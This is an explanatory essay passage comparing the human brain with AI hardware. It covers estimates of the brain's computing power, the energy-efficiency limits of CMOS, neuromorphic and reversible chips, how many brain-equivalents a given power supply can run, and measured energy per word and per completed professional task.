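Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹. An amount that is enough may not be the minimum, since a better design might need far less. Nor is it an "equivalent" of the brain, because the brain isn't built from floating-point operations and no number of them is equivalent to it until someone says in what respect.

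A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would not automatically be as capable as a person. In 2020 a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and had a tenth of that computing power, and the Fugaku supercomputer had 400 times as much, but the software needed to match a person did not exist. For AI systems, producing that software means training them.

A computer also needs memory. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. That is 200 to 2,000 times the memory of the largest of the 170 AI accelerators (chips or systems built for AI's arithmetic) in the paper. A machine that does the same tasks as a brain may need less memory than this, just as it may need fewer FLOP/s.

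### Whether neurons do more than the models allow

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single large neuron in the cortex. Given the same inputs, the network had to predict the model neuron's voltage and the timing of each impulse to the millisecond. This took seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running such a network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons the total is about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times his central figure. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. When the team removed its effect, a single hidden layer was enough.

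The experiment measures how hard a neuron is to predict with one kind of tool, which may have little to do with how much useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team also thought that a smaller network might be enough to predict the neuron. The energy budget gives another reason for doubt. Even an ideal machine could only just manage 10²¹ bit-erasing operations per second on 20 watts, and the fly's nerve cells were far from ideal, so neurons can't literally be doing that many. Beniaguev's team proposed a better test, teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits.

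Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, may do more than add those inputs up. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the addition takes 1,000 FLOP, and converting the sum into an output takes perhaps 10 more. If each of ten branches first converts its own subtotal in the same way, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. A branching tree can't have more subtotals than inputs, so even the extreme case needs only about 11 times as much computing.

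But this argument depends on a model that updates every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when an impulse arrives. If every synapse needed one FLOP per millisecond, the synapses alone would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Some brain simulations do update every synapse at every step, but others update a synapse only when an impulse arrives, so programmers may use constant updating for convenience.

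### Whether less would do

The brain's activity may also be redundant. By one estimate, the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Single neurons are noisy, so the brain may need many of them to represent one quantity reliably, whereas a digital computer could store it once.

Counting parts also badly overestimates the computing power of a machine that people understand. The V100 has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, it would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real figure. Estimating the brain's computing power by counting synaptic events could be the same mistake.

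Cases of missing brain tissue are weaker evidence. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and some people born without one are reportedly only mildly impaired. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, and some tasks, such as surgery, probably depend on it.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. The redundancy argument does seem stronger than the single-neuron result, because it is based on recordings of living brains, while Beniaguev's network imitated another computer model. But neither side had a working simulation of a nervous system to support it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. By 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide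 range of situations, so nobody had shown that one FLOP per synaptic event is enough even for a worm.

### What one synaptic event is worth

Dividing these FLOP/s figures by 20 watts gives the efficiency a chip would need to do the brain's work with the same energy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts current AI hardware at about 10¹² FLOP per joule in sustained use, after losses from moving data, cooling and idle circuits. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, which went into volume production in 2026, has a peak rating of about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That rating is for 4-bit numbers and networks with many zeros, which the chip can skip.

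| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with a chip in sustained use | Compared with Rubin's peak rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Chip leads 2 times | Chip leads 50 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain leads 50 times | Brain leads 2 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain leads 5,000 times | Brain leads 200 times |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Brain leads 50 million times | Brain leads 2 million times |

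The brain's lead in each row is calculated on the assumption that no program could do the same work with fewer FLOP. If a program needed only a tenth as many, the lead would be a tenth as large.

Sharma assumes that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁶ as the central value, and concludes that it is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as chips in sustained use. The FLOP/s range comes from earlier literature, so this adds little new evidence. It also excludes estimates below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, under which chips would compare most favourably with the brain.

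Olin-Ammentorp instead compares synaptic events directly with chip operations. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.7 impulses per second, the brain produces 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, although some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or pass that level. By this measure the brain is still more efficient than most chips, but by much less than the 5,000 times in the table. The comparison counts one synaptic event as one operation, which Olin-Ammentorp concedes is a crude simplification.

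The result depends almost entirely on how many FLOP a synaptic event is worth. A chip at 10¹² FLOP per joule performs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, the chip matches it when each event is worth 0.2 FLOP. At 1 FLOP per event, the brain does 5 times as much computation as the chip, and at 100 FLOP it does 500 times as much. A chip that sustained Rubin's peak rating would match the brain at 5 FLOP per event. The value could be below 1 FLOP, because if ten neurons carry the same signal, a program can treat their ten events as one. Nobody has measured this value, and it can't be worked out from better data on chips.

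### A million times faster

Bostrom's million-fold advantage in speed is about right when comparing individual components. The fastest neurons recorded in slices of human cortex fire about 450 times per second, and the V100's clock is about two million times faster. The clock is at least a billion times faster than an average neuron, which fires once per second or less. Fast nerve fibres carry impulses at around 100 metres per second, while signals in a cable travel at about 200 million metres per second, also about two million times faster.

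But a chip can't do all of a neuron's work in one tick of its clock. A neuron adds up 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, and a chip has far fewer arithmetic circuits than the brain has synapses, so each circuit has to serve many simulated neurons in turn. Carlsmith describes a case in which such sharing outweighed a large speed advantage. Programmers simulated every transistor of the 6502, an old microprocessor whose clock ticks about a million times per second. Their computer's clock was about 1,000 times faster, but the simulated chip ran about 1,000 times slower than the real one.

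How fast a machine can think depends on its total FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s needed to think at human speed. If the requirement is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a V100 could at best think at a tenth of human speed, while a Rubin accelerator at its peak of 5 × 10¹⁶ could reach 50 times human speed. If the requirement is 10¹⁷, the Rubin accelerator could reach only half of human speed. These speeds assume that memory and data connections don't slow the computation.

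A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would need 10²¹ FLOP/s on the 10¹⁵ estimate, and would draw a gigawatt at 10¹² FLOP per joule. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres had about 2 to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s suitable for AI in 2024, so one such machine would have used between a tenth and a half of that capacity. It would also have to split the work among at least 20,000 Rubin accelerators, and steps that depend on one another can't run at the same time. The brain needs few such steps, and makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once. In the tenth of a second that a person takes to recognise an image, even a neuron firing 100 times per second produces only ten impulses.

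Hardware with a separate circuit for every neuron would come closest to Bostrom's millionfold speedup, because it could simulate all the neurons at the same time. But even if each operation used no more energy than in the brain, running a million times faster would take a million times the brain's 20 watts, or 20 megawatts.

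## How much more efficient computer chips can become

Almost all processors today are CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) chips. They store each bit (a 0 or 1) as electric charge, and turn most of that charge's energy into heat when the bit changes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy that modern chips use. The table gives some of them in femtojoules (1 fJ = 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

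| Step | Energy (fJ) | Compared with one 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 | below 0.7 |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 | 1 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 | 4 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 to 67 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 | 33 |

The memory figure is for a single bit. Fetching two 16-bit numbers takes 160,000 fJ, about a thousand times the energy of multiplying them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an even larger ratio for 32-bit numbers, with about 20 fJ to add two numbers and 1.3 million fJ to fetch them. So chips, like the cortex in Levy and Calvert's budget, use far more energy for communication than for computation.

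Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but shrinking a chip does little to make its wires more efficient. The charge that a centimetre of wire takes up per volt has hardly changed in the last 10 to 20 years, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Memory speed has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic, but their memory could deliver data only 17 times faster.

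The energy used to fetch data from memory matters a great deal for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and need most or all of their parameters for each. Fetching one 16-bit parameter takes 80,000 fJ, while the multiplication and addition that use it take about 300 fJ in total. A chip that serves a single user therefore spends about 270 times as much energy on memory as on arithmetic. Operators reduce the memory energy per user by batching, in which the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for many users. On these figures, memory and arithmetic use equal energy at a batch of about 270 users. Olin-Ammentorp notes that beyond some batch size, which depends on the model, adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

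### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become by adding the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

$E$ is the energy of one 4-bit operation. $Q_S$ is the heat from one transistor switch and $N_T$ is the number of switches. In the second term, $N$ is the number of wires that the chip charges, $L$ is their average length, $C_L$ is their capacitance per metre and $V$ is the voltage.

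They took a range for each quantity from physics and existing hardware. For $Q_S$, they started from the Landauer limit and allowed 10 to 100 times more for reliability, much as Cannell did. For $N_T$, they started from a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any tick, so the minimum is 30 switches. They set the maximum at 3,000 because real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic. The voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today. Byrnes's complaint about wasteful voltages in wires applies here too.

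If every quantity is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Ho and colleagues sampled the whole ranges many times and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, they assumed that a multiplication's energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The ceiling for 16-bit numbers is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². If the efficiency of such chips keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, closing that gap would take about 21 years.

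A chip at the efficiency ceiling would perform 9 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts, or 6 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. Both exceed Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, and the 4-bit figure nearly reaches the top of his main range. One 4-bit operation would use about a sixtieth of the energy that a synapse needs to release and process one packet of transmitter. Bostrom's "in principle" therefore looks right for elementary operations, even without a new kind of chip. But the only wires Ho and colleagues counted were the short ones inside the arithmetic unit. A real machine would also use energy to move data to and from memory, so it would fall short of the ceiling, perhaps by a lot.

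Some authors think that ordinary chips are much closer to their limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy at about 100 fJ per operation, but Ho and colleagues, whom it cites, estimate a minimum of 0.2 fJ for a 4-bit operation and about 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit one. Nvidia's Rubin already has a peak rating equivalent to 40 fJ per 4-bit operation.

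### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Sharma lists efficiency figures for Nvidia's Rubin chip and its predecessor, the B200. All except Rubin's training figure include calculations with zeros that the chips skip.

| Chip and number format | FLOP per joule | Improvement left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 times |
| B200, 16-bit, zeros skipped | 4 × 10¹² | about 70 times |
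| Rubin, 4-bit, training | 1.8 × 10¹³ | about 260 times |
| Rubin, 4-bit, inference, zeros skipped | 2.5 × 10¹³ | about 190 times |

By the square rule, the H100's rating is equivalent to 2.2 × 10¹³ 4-bit FLOP per joule, so Rubin is hardly any closer to the ceiling. Real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the rule predicts. In Sharma's figures, halving the number of bits improves efficiency by two to four times, whereas the rule always predicts four times.

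Rubin's progress is mostly in memory. It draws about twice as much power as the B200, but its memory delivers 22 terabytes per second instead of 8, so its circuits should spend less time waiting for data. These ratings don't measure efficiency in actual work, which Sharma's estimate still puts at about 10¹² FLOP per joule.

### Chips that imitate the brain

Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* describes for general readers how neuromorphic chips copy two features of the nervous system. The chips keep memory beside the circuits that use it and compute only when a signal arrives. Many run spiking networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses and are silent most of the time.

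Intel's largest announced system of this kind is Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It combines 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel (2024) claims up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks, which would be well above what ordinary AI hardware sustains. But according to a footnote in the announcement, the test network processed random noise, engineers had removed nine tenths of its connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time. So the test involved no useful task, and measured how well the hardware takes advantage of inactivity in the network.

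Intel also says Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses per second, which is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ per joule at full power. Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain is 24 to 240 times higher.

IBM's NorthPole chip keeps a network's parameters in on-chip memory but does not use spikes. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at image recognition. This result is more useful than Intel's, because recognising images is a real task and IBM makes the chip with an older manufacturing process.

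NorthPole's results for language models are harder to judge. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on 84 NorthPole cards. The servers and cards drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 10,300 tokens per second for 28 users, or about one joule per token. The model was as accurate as the original on 19 tests, although it used numbers with fewer bits. An earlier system ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 cards, which drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second. Adding the server's idle power of 615 watts gives about 0.045 joules per token. The larger model used about 20 times as much energy per token, although it had less than three times as many parameters.

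Each NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes, so a large model needs many chips. A model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards. The memory left over limits how many users can share the chips. Assuming two FLOP per parameter per token, the system running the 8-billion-parameter model did about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule when generating text, less than half a per cent of the hardware's rated 4-bit efficiency. The design delivers each user's tokens very quickly, one every 2.8 milliseconds. DeBole and colleagues did not compare it with a GPU running the same model, so their results don't show that NorthPole saves energy on language.

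Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, compared their system with GPUs. They adapted a model with 370 million parameters, tiny by current standards, whose main weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor. Extrapolating from one block of the model, they estimated that Loihi 2 would use 0.405 joules per token to write text for one user. Similar-sized models, run with 16-bit numbers on a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices, used 0.72 to 0.79 joules per token on short texts. One of the GPU models scored 51 per cent on six language tests, against 40 per cent for the Loihi model.

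An H100 used about 10 joules per token when generating text for one user with the same 370-million-parameter model, so Loihi looks much more efficient at that task. But a GPU can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel, and when reading a text of 16,000 tokens, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) found a similar effect in removing noise from audio. Loihi 2 used 32 times less energy than the small GPU when both processed one time step at a time, but only about 3 times less when the GPU processed ten at once.

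Later work reports larger gains. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a multi-chip Loihi 2 system that used up to ten times less energy than small GPUs. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) calculates that silencing more of the 370-million-parameter model's neurons would reduce its energy use per generated token by a further factor of 5.4. Because these results concern small models or small GPUs, they don't establish an advantage over data-centre GPUs that run large models for many users.

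Imitating the brain's spikes may not make chips more efficient. A spiking network can replace multiplication with addition, which takes about a fifth of the energy in the figures used by *STEP* (2025). But reading one bit from memory takes more than three times as much energy as the addition. Once *STEP* counted memory, a spiking network of the type used for language used more energy than an ordinary one with low-precision numbers. A comparison cited in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that spiking networks use less energy only under strict conditions, such as fewer than 6.4 per cent of neurons firing at a time. Lennie's energy budget suggests that the cortex easily meets that condition, but most artificial networks were not designed to.

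### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing would avoid the Landauer limit by not losing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It loses information when it outputs 0, because any of three pairs of inputs could have produced that output. A Toffoli gate has three inputs. It passes the first two on unchanged, and flips the third if they are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and no information is lost.

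In practice, reversible computing could save much more than $kT \ln 2$ per bit. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing reversible circuits, explains that a chip can return the charge in its transistors to the power supply only if it can undo the computation that put the charge there. Otherwise it loses the full switching energy, as chips do now. A reversible chip computes an answer, copies it, then runs the computation backwards to recover the charge. It has to move the charge slowly, because fast currents waste more energy in the wires. *RENESIS* describes energy use as roughly inversely proportional to the time taken, so an operation that takes ten times as long uses about a tenth of the energy.

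Keeping the information also takes space. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), general methods can make any program reversible, but the memory may grow with the square of the original amount, or the running time may grow exponentially. Reversible methods for specific problems can need much less extra time or memory. One standard method for finding shortest routes between $n$ places needs memory proportional to $n^3$ instead of $n^2$ when it is fully reversible, whereas a method for exploring a network needs at most a constant factor of extra time or memory. Reversible versions of existing chips will probably also be larger, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026).

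Slowness is a serious drawback because hardware is expensive. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for it would cost about $3,000. If a reversible version cost the same and ran at a tenth of the speed, it would take ten of them to match one H100. The owner would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible chips make more sense where power is scarce or hardware has become very cheap.

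The best-known prototype is Ice River, a test chip from the British company Vaire. In May 2025 the company claimed that its approach could halve the electricity used for many computations, but Kahn (2025) reported that nobody had independently verified this. In a later test, described in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit. If that is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy use, it implies a saving of 29 per cent, which is consistent with the test. Vaire's chief technology officer told eeNews Europe that the logic on the first chip was deliberately simple, with only adders and shift registers (which store bits and pass them along). The prototype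 shows that a working circuit can recycle some of its energy, but it is far from being able to run an AI model.

### How many brain-equivalents a gigawatt supports

About 8 billion human brains at 20 watts each draw 160 gigawatts. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, only part of it for AI. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, about a third of what the brains draw.

The number of brain-equivalents that a power supply can support is

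$$N = \frac{P\,\eta}{C},$$

where $P$ is the power in watts, $\eta$ is the efficiency in FLOP per joule and $C$ is the FLOP/s needed to match one brain. The table gives $N$ for one gigawatt, with Carlsmith's central estimate and both ends of his main range.

| Efficiency | If a brain needs 10¹³ FLOP/s | If it needs 10¹⁵ | If it needs 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained use now, 10¹² FLOP/J | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
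| Rubin's peak rating, 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2.5 billion | 25 million | 250,000 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 29 billion | 290 million | 2.9 million |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 470 billion | 4.7 billion | 47 million |

A gigawatt can power 50 million human brains. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, matching all 8 billion human brains would take 8,000 gigawatts at today's sustained efficiency, or 40 per cent of all the power humanity uses in any form. At the 4-bit efficiency ceiling, it would take 1.7 gigawatts.

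These counts again assume suitable software. The figures for chips leave out cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent to a data centre's energy use. The figure for brains leaves out the rest of the body, which uses about four times as much power as the brain and can't be switched off.

### Cheap electricity and scarce power

A machine can be far less efficient than a brain and still cost less in electricity than a worker earns, as the 20-kilowatt example from the prize thread showed. If a worker costs $30 an hour and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that does the same work can draw 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the power of a brain, before its electricity costs as much as the worker. At sustained efficiency, a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws one kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour. A machine with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would use $10 of electricity an hour.

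The chips cost more than the electricity. Spread over five years of constant use, the H100's price comes to 68 cents an hour, and its own electricity adds 7 cents. At its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would match one brain on the central estimate, for 75 cents an hour. On the 10¹⁷ estimate, matching a brain would take a hundred H100s and cost $75 an hour, more than the worker. So the argument holds for most of Carlsmith's range but fails near the top because of the price of hardware. However, a machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, over four times as many as a full-time employee, which makes up for part of the difference.

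Even if one machine is cheap, the world may not have enough electricity to run billions of them. At sustained efficiency, the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would run 55 million brain-equivalents, 0.7 per cent of the number of human brains, if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would run only 550,000. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calculates that if AI received 1 per cent of the world's power and chips became no more efficient, total capacity could not exceed about 10²³ FLOP/s, or 100 million brain-equivalents on the central estimate. It puts the yearly output of AI chips at roughly 10²² FLOP/s and cites an estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply them doubles every ten months. If total output kept growing at that rate, new chips would use that 1 per cent of the world's power in less than three years.

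The share of power and the efficiency can both change. The same paper puts efficiency gains at about 40 per cent a year, which would raise the cap almost thirtyfold in ten years. Buyers could also outbid other users of electricity. If a one-kilowatt machine replaced a $30-an-hour worker, its owner could pay nearly 300 times the current electricity price and still break even. Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not the constraint, since humanity could in theory give far more of its energy to computing. That is true of the total supply, but the total is little guide to how fast people can build power stations and grid connections. The long-run limits are remote. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines today's energy use with a pessimistic version of the CMOS ceiling and gets 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP per year, enough for about 2.5 trillion brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

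## Energy used to write a word and to complete a professional task

Comparing brains and chips operation by operation requires knowing how many FLOP one synaptic event is equivalent to, which nobody knows. Comparing finished work avoids this problem because it requires only the energy a person and a machine each use to produce the same result.

### Six joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and language models use per word. People speak at about 200 words per minute in conversation. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or 6 joules per word. He estimated the models' energy use from published measurements of 12 models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, assuming two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people did.

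The brain does much more than produce words during that minute, including seeing, hearing and regulating the body. Olin-Ammentorp attributes all of the brain's energy use to the words, because a speaker can't switch off the other functions. The machine measurements cover only the GPUs, not the rest of the server or the cooling.

The models' low figures also depend on batching, which shares the energy of loading the model's parameters among many users. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

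$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b},$$

where $b$ is the number of users, $k$ is the energy needed to load the model once, and $m$ is the energy that each user's own token adds. With the typical figures for memory and arithmetic in ordinary chips, a model with 70 billion parameters has a $k$ of about 5.6 joules and an $m$ of about 0.02. A word for a single user would take 11 joules, nearly twice the brain's figure. With 32 users it would take 0.4 joules. Real systems use more, because this calculation leaves out idle circuits and the memory that holds each conversation. Even the tiny model that Abreu and colleagues ran for one user on an H100 used about 20 joules per word.

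A brain can't hold 32 conversations at once, but it can be efficient without doing so. The machine's advantage therefore applies to a busy data centre and may not extend to a robot that has to run its own model.

Batching doesn't make every model efficient either. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested 86 models that anyone can download, with the chips fully loaded. One 235-billion-parameter model still used about 3 joules per token, or 6 joules per word, the same as a brain uses when speaking. Tokens late in a long answer used 2 to 5 times as much energy as early ones, because long answers take up more memory and fewer fit into a batch.

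### Ten bits per second

Words are an uncertain measure of thinking. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how much information people convey in different activities, and found that the rate is usually around 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist makes ten keystrokes per second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder who solves it blindfolded needs about 5.5 seconds to memorise one, which is about 12 bits per second. The rates in their table range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

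A person whose brain uses 20 watts and whose behaviour conveys 10 bits per second uses 2 joules per bit, more than 10¹⁵ times the energy used per bit at the blowfly's synapse. Almost none of the information that neurons exchange shows up in behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, and that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as much information as the whole person does.

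*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes per second about the outcome of a task, regardless of the effort involved. A chess player who thinks for 20 minutes and then picks one of 32 possible moves conveys five bits, or 0.004 bits per second, even if they thought hard the whole time.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the finding for conscious tasks. His objection matters less for energy per word, because keeping one's balance isn't part of the work being measured. It is harder to account for the thinking that comes before the words. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that his estimate assumes language is a necessary basis for thought,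 which many people would dispute.

Writing also takes far longer per word than talking. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) uses 300 words per hour, reportedly Mark Twain's output, as an average author's speed. At that rate the brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much as in conversation. A machine's energy per word also varies, because a model may write thousands of hidden tokens of reasoning before it gives a short reply. Energy per word is therefore a fair measure only when the person and the machine do the same amount of reasoning per word, and energy per finished task is a better one.

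### Chat answers and delegated tasks

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use per task and adjusted them to cover the whole server and its share of cooling and power losses. The table converts the typical values into how long a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

| Task | Watt-hours (range) | Brain-time at 20 watts | Body-time at 100 watts |
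|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 108 hours | 22 hours |

A short chat answer has 250 to 500 tokens, or about 125 to 250 words, so it takes 5 to 10 joules per word, roughly what a brain uses to speak the same text. Large commercial models therefore no longer use less energy than a speaker's brain when the whole data centre's consumption is included. But a brain composing the text at 300 words per hour would use 25 to 50 times as much energy as the machine.

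The evidence gets weaker further down the table. For the default versions of the big chatbots, five independent estimates agree within a factor of 1.8. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study. The figure for a delegated task comes from one analyst's record of their own use of coding agents. An agent calls the model many times and rereads a growing amount of text at each call, and no company discloses how much energy the rereading takes. The analyst assumed that rereading takes 1 to 25 per cent of the energy of reading new text, and this accounts for most of the range in the estimate for a delegated task.

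Mathematics competitions allow a rough comparison of the energy that models and people use to reason. Yang and Armour tested models on the AIME, a difficult American contest for school students. Among models that scored above 80 per cent, the GPUs used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. The contest allows three hours for 15 problems, so the brain of a student who solved all of them would use 4 watt-hours per answer. The most efficient model used less than that, and its total would still be only about 2.5 watt-hours if the rest of the data centre added 70 per cent, as Google's figures suggest. For the least efficient model, the GPUs alone used about 12 times as much energy as the student's brain.

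Such large differences between equally capable systems are common. In Yang and Armour's main comparison, most set-ups typically used 3 to 5 times as much energy as another set-up that scored at least as well. Switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by 3.7 on average. A single energy figure therefore cannot represent AI in a comparison with the brain.

### Experts and machines on 220 tasks

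The figure for delegated tasks doesn't show how long a person would have needed, or whether the machine did the work properly. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured energy, time and quality together on 220 tasks from GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI published in 2025. The tasks come from 44 occupations and include planning a factory schedule to clear a backlog and turning an investigator's notes into a report.

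For each task, an expert had completed the work without AI and recorded the time it took. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, then did the same task on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 20 tasks running at once. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared the two results, which were not marked as human or AI work. GLM succeeded if Gemini rated its result at least as good as the expert's.

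Weighted by the economic size of each occupation, the average attempt took 23 minutes and used 0.430 megajoules (119 watt-hours), enough to run a brain for 6 hours. This energy use is close to Bahi's 150 watt-hours for a delegated task, although Zeinali and colleagues measured the hardware's energy use instead of counting tokens.

The judge is a weak point because it agreed with human experts about success or failure on only 23 of the 32 tasks checked (72 per cent). People may not agree with one another much more often, since an earlier study of similar comparisons found 65 per cent agreement between humans. But with so few tasks checked, the true success rate could be noticeably higher or lower than the measured one.

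A fair comparison has to charge the machine for its failures. With the same weights, the success rates of the 13 groups of occupations average 58 per cent. The energy per success is then

$$\frac{0.430\ \text{MJ}}{0.58} \approx 0.74\ \text{MJ} \approx 206\ \text{watt-hours}.$$

The experts spent about 3.2 hours on each task at which GLM succeeded. In that time, an expert's brain used 64 watt-hours and the whole body used 320. The machine used about three times as much energy as the brain and about a third less than the body.

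The brain also used less energy in all 13 groups. The machine came closest in architecture and engineering, where it used 1.6 times the brain's energy per success. In healthcare, where it succeeded only 28 per cent of the time, it used about 7 times as much. Some groups contain only five or ten tasks, so the ranking of the groups could easily change.

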